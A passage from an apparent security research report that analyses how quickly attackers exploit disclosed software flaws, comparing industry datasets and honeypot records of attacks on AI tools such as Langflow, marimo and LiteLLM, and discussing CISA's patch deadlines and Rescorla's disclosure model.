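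The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. By then the attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the malicious files had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines studied before disclosure.

The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported. It could not detect attacks through websites or track malware that changed its form with each copy. Some of the attacks may have started before 2008, when the logs began. Of the flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, 42% appeared in the data within 30 days. The study covered Windows and its applications, so its figures may not apply to servers that anyone can reach from the internet.

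For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart had unusual access to data on more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the flaws remained undetected for an average of 6.9 years, and developers needed a median of 22 days to turn one into a working exploit. These figures measure how long the flaws stayed secret and how long exploits took to build, not how soon attacks follow a public exploit.

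Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports a risk below 1% that an outsider will find and publish the same flaw within the first 90 days. If rediscovery were still that rare, Project Zero and Anthropic would have a weak case for 30-day deadlines. But the study's data stop in 2016, long before researchers used AI to look for flaws, and Lawfare cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. The data also record only when a flaw became public, so they leave out any second attacker who found it and kept quiet.

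### Attackers who do not wait for an exploit

Public exploits usually appear quickly or not at all. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues examined 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time from publication of the CVE to publication of the exploit was two days, but the mean was 91 days because some exploits came much later. The study measured the time until an exploit was published, not until an attack, and many of these exploits may never have been used in one.

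Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that 6.5% of the CVEs published since 2017 had exploit code and 3.7% had evidence of attacks, but only 1.3% had both. So only a fifth of the flaws with public exploit code had known attacks, and about two-thirds of the flaws with known attacks had no public exploit code. The second share is probably too high, because Cyentia's sources will have missed some exploits. Even so, the time from exploit to attack can't be measured for many flaws, because there is no record of one or the other.

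*The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) measured the order of events directly. The researchers rented about 300 servers at a time from Amazon, keeping each for about ten minutes before replacing it with one at a new address. The servers accepted any connection and recorded what was sent, without replying. Between March 2021 and March 2023 the researchers used some five million addresses. They then searched the recordings with detection rules from Cisco. Cisco had written some of these rules after the traffic arrived, which let the researchers spot attacks on flaws that had been secret at the time. They found about 146,000 attacks on 63 new vulnerabilities.

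They fitted these to CERT/CC's six events. The table shows how often one event preceded another, first counting each vulnerability once, by its earliest attack, and then counting every attack.

| Order of events | Share of vulnerabilities | Share of individual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge before attack | 90% | 99% |
| Public exploit before attack | 39% | 95% |
| Detection rule before attack | 56% | 95% |

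In 61% of cases, the first attack came before any exploit was public. Under CERT/CC's model, the exploit would come first half the time by chance. Yet 95% of the individual attacks came after an exploit was public. A few capable attackers probably moved first and a much larger number followed. These figures don't show whether the published exploits drew the larger group, because attacks might have spread anyway once the flaws were known.

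The third row is weak evidence about patches, because Pauley and colleagues lacked good data on them. They instead treated Cisco's detection rules as the fix and assumed that customers installed each rule immediately. The 95% overstates the safety of an operator who has no such rules or who gets the free ones 30 days later.

Another limitation is that the servers do not respond, so an attacker who first checks whether a machine runs Ollama, for example, might move on without sending the exploit. The researchers believe that some of the very early attacks were aimed at other software and would have worked on the new flaw only by accident. The 63 flaws are also a small and severe group, with a median severity score of 9.8.

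Pauley and colleagues also compared their dates with CISA's list, which included 44 of the 63 flaws. For half of those 44, the servers had recorded an attack more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw. Intervals that use the CISA listing date as the date of first attack may therefore be weeks too long.

### The industry averages

Warnings about faster attacks cite Mandiant's series more often than any other. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives the first three averages, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites the 2023 average, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

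| Period | Mandiant's mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the last figure to mean that attacks "routinely" begin before a patch exists. They do, but the average alone is not enough to prove it, because a few very early attacks can make a mean negative, as flaw A did. The 2023 counts in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, are better evidence. Of the 138 flaws from that year that Mandiant knew attackers had used, 97 (about 70%) were zero-days and 41 were n-days.

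With that split, the average would be minus seven days if attacks began an average of 19 days before the patch for zero-days and 21 days after it for n-days: (0.7 × −19) + (0.3 × 21) = −7. If only 60% of the flaws were zero-days, the same timings would give an average of minus three. The average can therefore fall because Mandiant learns of more zero-days, even when nobody attacks any flaw sooner. An operator choosing an update schedule needs the n-day figure, 21 days in this example, which the published average doesn't show.

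Mandiant's researchers saw this problem in their own data for 2021 and 2022. Duo reports that attackers exploited 41% of n-days within weeks of disclosure in the previous period, and 44% within two months in 2021 and 2022. The researchers thought that attacks on n-days might have become slightly slower even as the overall average time to exploitation fell. A few cases also had a large effect on that average. Seven of the 246 flaws had no patch, so Mandiant set an artificial end date for them. Without those dates, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32.

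Attacks on n-days can still be fast. CPO Magazine reports that in 2023, attackers exploited 12% of the n-days in Mandiant's sample within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The sample had only 41 n-days, so 12% is about five flaws.

The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The large gap between mean and median suggests that CISA listed most flaws within days and a minority after months. A shorter interval could mean faster attacks, faster work at CISA, or both.

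Garrity counted 495 newly attacked flaws for the first half of 2026. They could date from any year because VulnCheck starts with evidence of attacks. In 23.43% of cases, that evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 28.93% in 2025. Yet the median interval also fell, from 120 days to 80. Garrity describes this interval both as the time to the first evidence and as the time to VulnCheck's own listing, although the two can differ.

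VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of Garrity's analysis, shows the spread around the median. The percentages are of the 495 flaws.

| First evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| 1–4 years after | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years after | 55 | 11% |

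Defenders had no warning before attacks on almost a quarter of the flaws, while 30% had been public for more than a year before attacks began. The delays vary so widely that no single number, including the median of 80 days, summarizes them well.

### Why the figures disagree

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at the Luxembourg centre, tried to date each event for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attacks, using only machine-readable public records. When the evidence came after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days. *Certifying Ghosts* reports an average of about three hours for 2026. The table lists these figures alongside the industry's latest.

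| Source | Interval | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack | Flaws that Mandiant tracked, 2025 | Mean −7 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) | Publication to first public exploit | Exploited flaws published in 2026 | Mean about 3 hours |
| Rapid7 | Publication to CISA listing | 2025 | Median 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Publication to first evidence of attack | First evidence in early 2026, any year of publication | Median 80 days |
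| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first evidence of attack | Evidence after disclosure, any year | Median 298 days |

All five leave out flaws with no observed attacks, which are the great majority. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* found evidence that 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019, or under 3%, had been attacked by mid-2020. Only 6% of those 473 ever affected more than one organisation in a hundred. VulnCheck's ratio of newly attacked to newly published flaws was 1.4% in early 2026. A median of five days therefore describes only the small group of flaws that people have seen attacked, and does not mean that half of all new flaws come under attack within five days.

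Data for recent years are also incomplete. Suppose that the ten invented flaws all became public on the same day and an analyst stopped counting 30 days later. Flaws I and J would be missing because nobody had attacked them yet. The mean time from publication to attack would fall from six days to minus ten, and the mean time from publication to listing would fall from 60 days to about 7, although the attackers' behaviour was the same. A chart that compares recent flaws with flaws from years ago will nearly always show attacks speeding up.

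*Certifying Ghosts* has this problem in both its earliest and latest years. It compares two versions of a "Zero Day Clock", a chart of the average time to exploit by year of publication. In one version, which uses the dates when flaws entered a European catalogue, the average falls from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. But the data end on 1 July 2026, so no flaw from that year could have an interval longer than six months. Almost every entry in the catalogue is also on CISA's list, which began on 3 November 2021. If the dates come from that list, as the overlap suggests, a flaw published in January 2018 would have a recorded interval of at least 3.8 years, even if criminals attacked it the next day.

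The three-hour figure comes from the other version, which measures the time until the first public exploit, not the first attack. Exploits can become public within hours because researchers often publish one with their account of the flaw, as Wiz nearly did with the Container Toolkit. The two versions also use largely the same flaws, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

Observers have also become better at noticing attacks. Garrity counts 79 organisations that were each the first to report at least one attack in early 2026. Patchstack was first most often. Like several other companies, it has assigned CVEs to large numbers of flaws in WordPress plugins since 2024. A third of the 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins. Fewer people were watching this software in 2018, so the same attacks might have gone unrecorded or come to light years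 later. Better observation can also make intervals longer, when somebody notices an attack on an old flaw.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced every date to its source. Of 3,756 dates recorded for the first attack, 2,401 were actually the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from direct observation, mainly by honeypots. Of the listing dates, 1,041 fell on days when someone listed or imported a whole backlog, including the first day of CISA's catalogue, when the agency listed 287 flaws. The median of 298 days excludes these backlogs but is still based mostly on listing dates, so it is probably far longer than attacks took to begin.

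Their first attempt contained a worse error. One program recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, which affected 40% of the dates. Correcting this and adjusting the set of flaws to match cut the number apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. A second catalogue filled in missing dates with the time the CVE appeared, which would have more than doubled a later count, from 69 to 157, if left uncorrected. Both mistakes made attackers look faster, and readers of an ordinary industry report cannot check for them.

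Patches are even harder to date. Only 590 of the 3,758 flaws had a recorded fix date, and it was often when Red Hat or another distributor packaged the fix, not when the fix was first released. This gap affects open-source AI software in particular, because most projects publish new versions without a machine-readable record of which flaws they fixed and when. Anyone measuring the time from patch to attack has to reconstruct it from the project's release history.

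### Has AI shortened the gap?

Mandiant's average had already fallen from 63 days to 32 by 2022. AI coding agents cannot explain that drop because no useful ones existed yet. They could have contributed to the later decline, but Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI" and attributes the vast majority of that year's breaches to ordinary human and system failures. Mandiant investigates serious intrusions, so it would have been well placed to notice any sudden change.

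If AI can quickly turn a patch into an attack, as Silvanovich argues, its effect should be clearest on n-days. A fall in the combined average for zero-days and n-days does not test that claim. A better test is to count how many of the flaws published in a given period are attacked within a fixed time, and to count zero-days separately. Each period's flaws are then observed for the same length of time, and an increase in zero-days does not hide what happens after publication.

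Garrity's count comes close to such a test. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of attacks within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in his figures for 2024 and 2025. Vendors and researchers published 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, so a smaller share was attacked that quickly. This is the best available evidence against a general acceleration, but the count includes flaws that attackers used before publication. It would also stay the same if attacks that once came on day 20 now came on day 2, which would matter a great deal to anyone who updates weekly.

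The growth in CVEs could also explain why VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80. When there are many more new flaws, the ones attackers start exploiting in any given month will be younger on average, even if each flaw is no more likely to be attacked than before.

Garrity also looked at flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. He concludes that fears about AI-assisted discovery have been exaggerated. The comparison does suggest that criminals don't find these flaws unusually attractive. But it provides almost no evidence of how fast a criminal with AI can attack, because defenders found and reported these flaws, and most were recent enough that attackers could still use them.

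His data also stop in June 2026, and models have improved considerably since then. A more recent case is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP that apparently included the one Calif and Wiz had found independently. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

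The time from patch to attack was therefore at most five days if an attack on a decoy counts, while the time to the first mass attack was not yet known. PHP2Shell would be a very fast case in honeypot statistics but might not appear in a count of victims. The result is also weak evidence of what attackers could have done to an unprepared public. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites, and OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare had prepared protections before publication. Defenders prepare this much for few flaws in AI tools, and attackers have attacked some of those tools within hours.

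On this evidence, AI may have shortened the time between a public exploit and attacks for particular flaws, but nobody has shown that it has done so generally. That offers operators little reassurance, because evidence of attacks often arrives months late. A change that began in the autumn of 2026 would not be visible in these catalogues until well into 2027.

### The three-day deadline for US agencies

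The US government has already acted on the assumption that attacks will come faster. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026) reports CISA's warning that AI may further shorten the time between disclosure and attack. CISA also cited the growing number of flaws found with AI, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA urges everyone else to take a similar approach.

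Four questions determine how urgent a fix is, according to ExecutiveGov:

- Can the public reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

In the most urgent cases, Garrity notes, agencies have three days.

VulnCheck's distribution roughly shows what such a deadline can achieve. For the 23% of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication, even an immediate update comes after the first attack, although it still protects machines not yet attacked. For the 61% with no evidence of attack in the first month, an update within a month would usually have been soon enough. A three-day rule makes the most difference for the remaining 15%. Nobody can identify that group on the day of publication, so CISA has to rely on signs of risk.

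Postponing the other updates makes sense for the same reason. Few published flaws are ever attacked, so an agency that rushed every update would spend most of its effort on flaws that no criminal will use, and might take longer to reach the ones that matter. The severity score is a poor way to choose which flaws to fix first. In *Certifying Ghosts*, the median time to exploit for flaws from 2024 to 2026 was between 3 and 11 days in every severity band, and the most severe flaws were not exploited noticeably sooner. The data for recent years are incomplete, but this affects all the bands.

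The question about the KEV catalogue has the opposite weakness, because CISA may list a flaw weeks after attacks begin. An agency that waited for CISA to list the browser flaw in Ray would have run the vulnerable version for nine months after Anyscale fixed it. It would still have been waiting for the two Langflow flaws to be listed when Garrity wrote. The other three questions can be answered before anyone notices an attack, so they are more useful for new AI software that few people are watching.

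## AI tools attacked within hours of disclosure

In March 2026, someone tried to break into decoy servers running Langflow, a visual builder for AI workflows, 20 hours after a flaw in it became public. The security company Sysdig, which ran the decoys, reported four more cases that spring. In those, the first attempt to attack an AI tool came between 4 and 36 hours after an advisory. Attackers mostly had no existing exploit to copy, but the advisories contained enough detail to write one. The owner of an exposed AI tool may therefore have less than a day to act. It is less clear how often this happens, because Sysdig published its fast cases without counting the flaws that nobody attacked.

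### Langflow in 2025

Langflow users can write workflow steps in Python, and the program checks their code for errors. Before version 1.3.0, anyone could send code to the checking function without logging in. The function was not supposed to run the code, but Python runs some parts of a definition as it reads them, so an attacker could put commands there. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai noticed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, within minutes of opening the source code.

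| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Horizon3.ai reports the flaw to Langflow |
| 28 February | Horizon3.ai adds an exploit to its own security testing product |
| 5 March | Langflow's developers put a fix in the public code |
| 31 March | They release version 1.3.0 |
| 7 April | The CVE record appears |
| 9 April | Another researcher publishes an exploit, and Horizon3.ai follows with its own |
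| 10 April | Honeypots run by the SANS Technology Institute record the first request |
| 12 April | Requests rise sharply, and VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited |
| 5 May | CISA lists it |

The first request came one day after the exploit became public, ten days after the patched release and 36 days after the fix appeared in the public code. Ten days was enough for people who install every release. Others had little warning, because the release notes mentioned the fix only as "auth current user on code validation" in a long list of changes (Ullrich, 2025, *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*).

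Ullrich called the requests vulnerability scans, but they tested servers by using the flaw to try to read a standard system file. VulnCheck dated its listing to the day of Ullrich's post, so it probably treated the same requests as attacks. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) could not establish whether CISA had relied on them too.

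Unmistakable attacks followed. Trend Micro described criminals who first collected the addresses of exposed Langflow servers. The network company Akamai found attackers using the flaw to build botnets, which are groups of captured machines that flood websites with traffic. By mid-June, attempts to use the exploit had come from more than 370 IP addresses within a month, according to SecurityWeek. The number of Langflow servers visible on the internet had grown from about 470 in early May to more than 1,600, but nobody knew how many still ran a vulnerable version.

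### Langflow in 2026, and what "no public exploit" means

Langflow also lets an owner share a workflow with people who have no account. The server builds the workflow when a visitor requests it. CVE-2026-33017 let the visitor send a different version containing arbitrary code, which the server then ran.

GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attempt to 16:04 the next day. Over 35 minutes, four addresses sent the same harmless test command, probably on behalf of one person using the scanning tool Nuclei. Nearly 25 hours after the advisory, a more determined intruder began copying keys and passwords from a decoy's settings. Sysdig counted six addresses in 48 hours. Two of them sent their findings to the same machine, so as few as two people may have been behind all six.

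Sysdig stresses that nobody had posted an exploit program on GitHub. However, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379*, which reproduces the advisory's text, has a section headed "Proof of Concept" with numbered steps and a record of six successful runs in six attempts. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) shows that the GitHub version last changed eleven minutes after publication, so the attackers probably had access to that section. By CERT/CC's definition, the exploit therefore became public with the advisory, and the attackers only had to automate it.

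The method may have been available earlier. On 10 February, five weeks before the advisory, depthfirst (2026) published an account of running code through the function behind Langflow's shared workflows. Sysdig set up its Langflow decoys within hours of the advisory, so the decoys could not have recorded any attacks based on that account before then.

An advisory alone can be enough to exploit a missing check, because the attacker only needs to know which part of the program accepts the request and what to send. In marimo, a notebook program data scientists use to write and run Python, one function gave the user a command line on the server. GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026) identifies that function and explains that, unlike neighbouring functions, it never checked for a login, so the attacker only had to connect to it. Exploiting a memory error, such as the one in Redis, takes far more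 work after reading the advisory, because the attacker still has to find a way to control what the memory holds.

Vaguer advisories would probably not slow attackers much, because these tools are open source and anyone can find the flaw by reading the fix. Operators who cannot update at once also need enough detail to know which function to block.

Sysdig argues that a language model can now write an exploit using a detailed advisory as its prompt. That is plausible, but Sysdig's evidence is weak. In its account of the marimo attack, it infers from the speed that attackers are using AI, but also says the intruder appeared to explore manually.

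### Six measurements

The table lists the two Langflow cases and four later ones. LMDeploy is a model server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and PraisonAI is a framework for running groups of AI agents.

| Software | Clock starts | First attempt | Hours | Exploit public? | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Public exploit, 9 April 2025 | 10 April | About 24 | Yes | Requests tried to read a system file |
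| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Advisory, 17 March 2026 | 18 March | 20.0 | In the advisory | Ran a test command; a later intruder copied keys |
| marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | Advisory, 8 April 2026 | 9 April | 9.7 | No separate one | Copied a file of credentials |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | GitHub's central listing, 21 April 2026 | 22 April | 12.5 | No separate one | Looked for cloud credentials and internal services |
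| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | GitHub's central listing, 24 April 2026 | 26 April | 36.1 | Attacker did not need one | Searched for stored keys |
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | Advisory, 11 May 2026 | 11 May | 3.7 | Attacker did not need one | Requested the list of agents |

The marimo intruder was the quickest to do real damage. According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), the intruder tested the flaw, came back two minutes later to look around, and on a third visit, which lasted less than three minutes, took credentials that Sysdig had faked. The flaw had no CVE identifier yet, so a scanner that looks for CVEs would have missed it. The advisory listed versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, while marimo's notice extends the range to 0.22.5. Someone running version 0.22 could have read the advisory that night and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

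LMDeploy fetches images for a model, and it did not check where an image address led. An attacker could give it the address of a private service and make the server contact that service. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records ten requests in eight minutes. They targeted, in order, the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials, a Redis database, a function that disconnects parts of an LMDeploy cluster from each other, and a MySQL database.

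The LiteLLM attacker went directly to the three database tables that hold the gateway's own keys, the keys to paid model accounts, and the server's settings. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026) takes this as a sign that the attacker had read LiteLLM's source code or had help from a language model. Clark saw no use of stolen keys afterwards and does not claim a confirmed break-in.

The figures for LMDeploy and LiteLLM depend heavily on which event the count starts from. A project first publishes an advisory on its own GitHub page, and GitHub may add it to a central database days later. Sysdig counts from the central listing because automatic alerts draw on it and nobody can easily search all the project pages. The first attempts to attack LMDeploy came 84 hours after the project's own advisory, and the first against LiteLLM came 127 hours after its advisory.

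Sysdig's choice suits operators who rely on alerts and want to know how long they have left. It is a poor measure of how fast attackers work, because attackers could also have read the project pages. Nobody can tell whether they did in LMDeploy's case, because Sysdig set up its decoy only after the central listing.

### What a decoy can show

Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that attackers ignore a decoy AI system, or honeypot, if it is too restricted, but can use it to attack other people if it is too open. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, builds decoys that imitate model servers, gateways and agents, and places them with several cloud companies and in several regions. If the same request arrives everywhere, it is probably part of a sweep of the whole internet. VulnCheck instead runs real vulnerable copies of the software, so intruders can carry out their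 attacks. Sysdig also uses several cloud companies, but none of its five posts gives the number of decoys.

Most of the traffic that reaches a decoy is probing or preparation rather than an attack in the strict sense. During the first 12 hours of the marimo case, 125 other addresses probed Sysdig's decoys and went no further. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469, or 88%, came from two addresses that sent models trivial questions, such as how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for servers that give free access to paid models, which is hostile preparation but exploits no software flaw.

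In a second campaign, the senders made each Ollama server contact an outside address to show that an attack had worked. GreyNoise judged that they were probably security researchers or bounty hunters. The first four addresses in the 2026 Langflow case used the same kind of callback, and GreyNoise suspects that the Ollama campaign also ran on Nuclei. The 20-hour attempt on Langflow may therefore have come from a researcher, so 25 hours is the safer figure for a criminal attack.

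The PraisonAI case is the fastest and the most doubtful. PraisonAI's older server came with its login switched off, so strangers could list its agents or start the owner's workflow. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-44338* that a program that identified itself as "CVE-Detector" requested the list twice and never started the workflow. The requests used the flaw, but it looks like someone was making a list of vulnerable servers. CISA does not count scanning as evidence of exploitation, so by that standard 3.7 hours is the time to the first scan. That speed still matters to owners because the newest packaged release was vulnerable when the advisory came out.

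### Fast cases and slow ones

Sysdig sells software that detects attacks on running machines, and in most of its posts it recommends that kind of protection, arguing that patches come too late. It publishes times and addresses that other companies can compare with their own records, so there is little reason to doubt the individual cases, but they may not be typical. If Sysdig had put up decoys for fifty flaws and seen quick attacks on only these five, it could have written the same five posts, with the same median of 12.5 hours.

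All five posts also cite the Zero Day Clock as proof of a wider trend, although the chart's recent data are incomplete. Sysdig's own figures do not fall steadily. In date order, they are 20, 9.7, 12.5, 36.1 and 3.7 hours.

A large group of decoys also records its first attack sooner than a single server does. Suppose that attackers choose servers at random and that each server waits ten days (240 hours), on average, for its first attack. A company with twelve decoys will then record its first attack after an average of 240 / 12 = 20 hours. Automated tools narrow the difference, because they can try every server they know of within minutes. However, *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes a vulnerable Langflow decoy that VulnCheck put online on 12 May 2026. The first intruder to take control of it arrived almost eight days later, a longer delay than the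 headlines suggest.

Some attacks on the same software came long after disclosure. On 22 April 2026, another intruder entered a VulnCheck decoy through CVE-2025-3248, more than a year after the patch. The intruder installed a cryptocurrency miner, switched off the machine's audit log and used a second Langflow flaw in June. VulnCheck did not list CVE-2024-37014, an older Langflow flaw, until August 2026. Sunkavally had mentioned it in April 2025 but thought it questionable because it seemed to assume that the attacker had a login or that the owner required none. However, Langflow logged any visitor in automatically by default.

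Other companies' decoys show a similar range of delays between disclosure and attack. Zenity Labs saw attempts on some LiteLLM flaws within a day of publication, but the company's *Proof Over Prediction* reports a five-day delay for a critical one. Operators should plan for an attack on the night a flaw is disclosed, because nobody can tell in advance which flaws will attract one that soon, though a typical flaw will not.

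### Public exploits with no reported attacks

Some flaws in AI software have had a public exploit for a long time without any known attack. The clearest public example is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw from Pwn2Own, for which Wiz published a complete three-line exploit in July 2025. The table compares it with other flaws on the features that seem most likely to matter.

| Flaw | Open to strangers on the internet? | Difficulty | What an intruder gains | Attacks |
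|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Yes, without a login | One request | Keys to models, databases and cloud accounts | Within about a day |
| marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | Yes, without a login | One connection | Keys and research data | Within 10 hours |
| Redis, CVE-2025-49844 | On about 60,000 servers without a login | Memory corruption | The application's data and the machine | Recorded 12 days after the patch, with 70% confidence |
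| Triton, CVE-2025-23316 | On many servers, without a login | One request | The models and the machine | None recorded in September 2025 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | No, the attacker's container must already be running | Three lines | The host and all its containers | None reported when the exploit came out |

Unlike the Container Toolkit, the tools attacked within hours could be reached over the internet without a login. The Container Toolkit's exploit was among the simplest, so ease of exploitation does not explain the difference. A harder exploit may explain why attackers took longer to target Redis than Langflow, but there are too few cases to be sure.

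Stored keys make a tool more attractive to attackers, and several of the intruders described here went for credentials first. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers on its LiteLLM decoys took the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file, which requires some knowledge of how LiteLLM works. But stored keys don't explain every attack. LMDeploy is a model server, much like Triton, and its attacker looked instead for the credentials of the cloud machine it ran on.

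Triton seems to have most of the features that drew attackers elsewhere. Details of its flaw appeared later and in a conference talk, which may have deterred some attackers. Attacks on it may also have gone unnoticed. Sysdig noticed the LMDeploy attack because it had set up an LMDeploy server to detect such attacks, and Triton is not among the services that Wiz names for its decoys.

Attacks can also be missed when they are recorded under the wrong identifier. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 1.9.2, that lets attackers run code through Langflow's shared workflows without logging in. It involves the same function as the flaw that attackers used in March and has every feature that made the earlier one attractive, yet it does not appear in VulnCheck's August table of exploited Langflow flaws. Attackers may have ignored it, but they may equally have used it and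 had their attacks counted under the older identifier, because requests to the same function look much alike.

### AI software on the KEV lists

By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on twelve Langflow flaws, eleven of them added that year. CISA had listed six.

| Langflow flaw | VulnCheck listing | CISA listing | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 |
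| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 |

The median delay was 17 days, but two of the six took about four and five months. CISA still had not listed the two flaws that VulnCheck had watched intruders use to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Publicity may affect the order in which CISA lists flaws. It added the marimo flaw on 23 April, two weeks after the first attack, and CISA's part of the CVE record, as reproduced by GCVE, links to Sysdig's post.

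By late August, CISA's list had at least ten entries for Langflow, LiteLLM, marimo and Ray, including six for Langflow and two for LiteLLM. One of the LiteLLM flaws, CVE-2026-42271, let a user who was testing a connection to an outside tool run any command on the server. Wiz saw attackers use it to install a miner that left almost nothing on the disk. Wiz also notes that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine this flaw with a second one that removes the need for a login.

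VulnCheck's list is longer. Garrity counted 28 AI flaws among its additions in the first half of 2026, about 6% of the total, and VulnCheck saw attackers use ten of them on its own decoys. Adding the Langflow flaws listed before and after that period brings the count to at least 33. About a third of these are in Langflow, partly because VulnCheck set up Langflow decoys to watch for attacks.

The contests tested a rather different set of products. Of the four products in the CISA count, only LiteLLM was among ZDI's AI targets in Berlin in either year, and none was in the AI category at zeroday.cloud. Contestants broke Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Megatron Bridge, which run on a developer's machine or process files and rarely listen for outside connections, so attacks on them would leave little trace on a decoy server. None of those contests offered a prize for Langflow, the AI tool with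 the most known attacks in these records.

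## Whether contests and disclosure reduce attacks

Contests and bounties get flaws fixed, but attackers can learn from the announcement of a fix how to attack anyone who has not installed it. In 2004, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that finding and publishing flaws probably does more harm than good, because criminals would never have found most of them. Later studies and contest results suggest that two people find the same flaw more often than he assumed. But by his reasoning, how quickly users update matters more than how often flaws are rediscovered.

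### Harm avoided and harm added

Rescorla imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program, and who can either report it or keep quiet. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the researcher reports the flaw, the vendor publishes a fix. Criminals then learn of the flaw and attack the many users who are slow to update.
2. If the researcher keeps quiet, nobody suffers unless a criminal finds the same flaw.
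3. A large program has so many flaws, and people find them in so nearly random an order, that a second person is unlikely to find that one.
4. Fixing one flaw out of so many hardly makes it harder for a criminal to find another.

The comparison needs three quantities:

- **H** is the harm from attacks after the flaw becomes public.
- **S** is the harm from attacks while only criminals know about it.
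- **p** is the chance that a criminal finds it if the researcher keeps quiet.

Reporting the flaw leads to harm H. Keeping quiet leads, with probability p, to harm S + H, because somebody eventually notices the secret attacks and the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the total harm only if

p × (S + H) > H

The left side is the harm avoided and the right side is the harm added. Two invented cases, measured in break-ins, give opposite answers.

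| | Users update slowly | Users update quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins after publication (H) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Break-ins during secret use (S) | 200 | 900 |
| Chance that a criminal finds the flaw (p) | 10% | 30% |
| Harm avoided, p × (S + H) | 120 | 300 |
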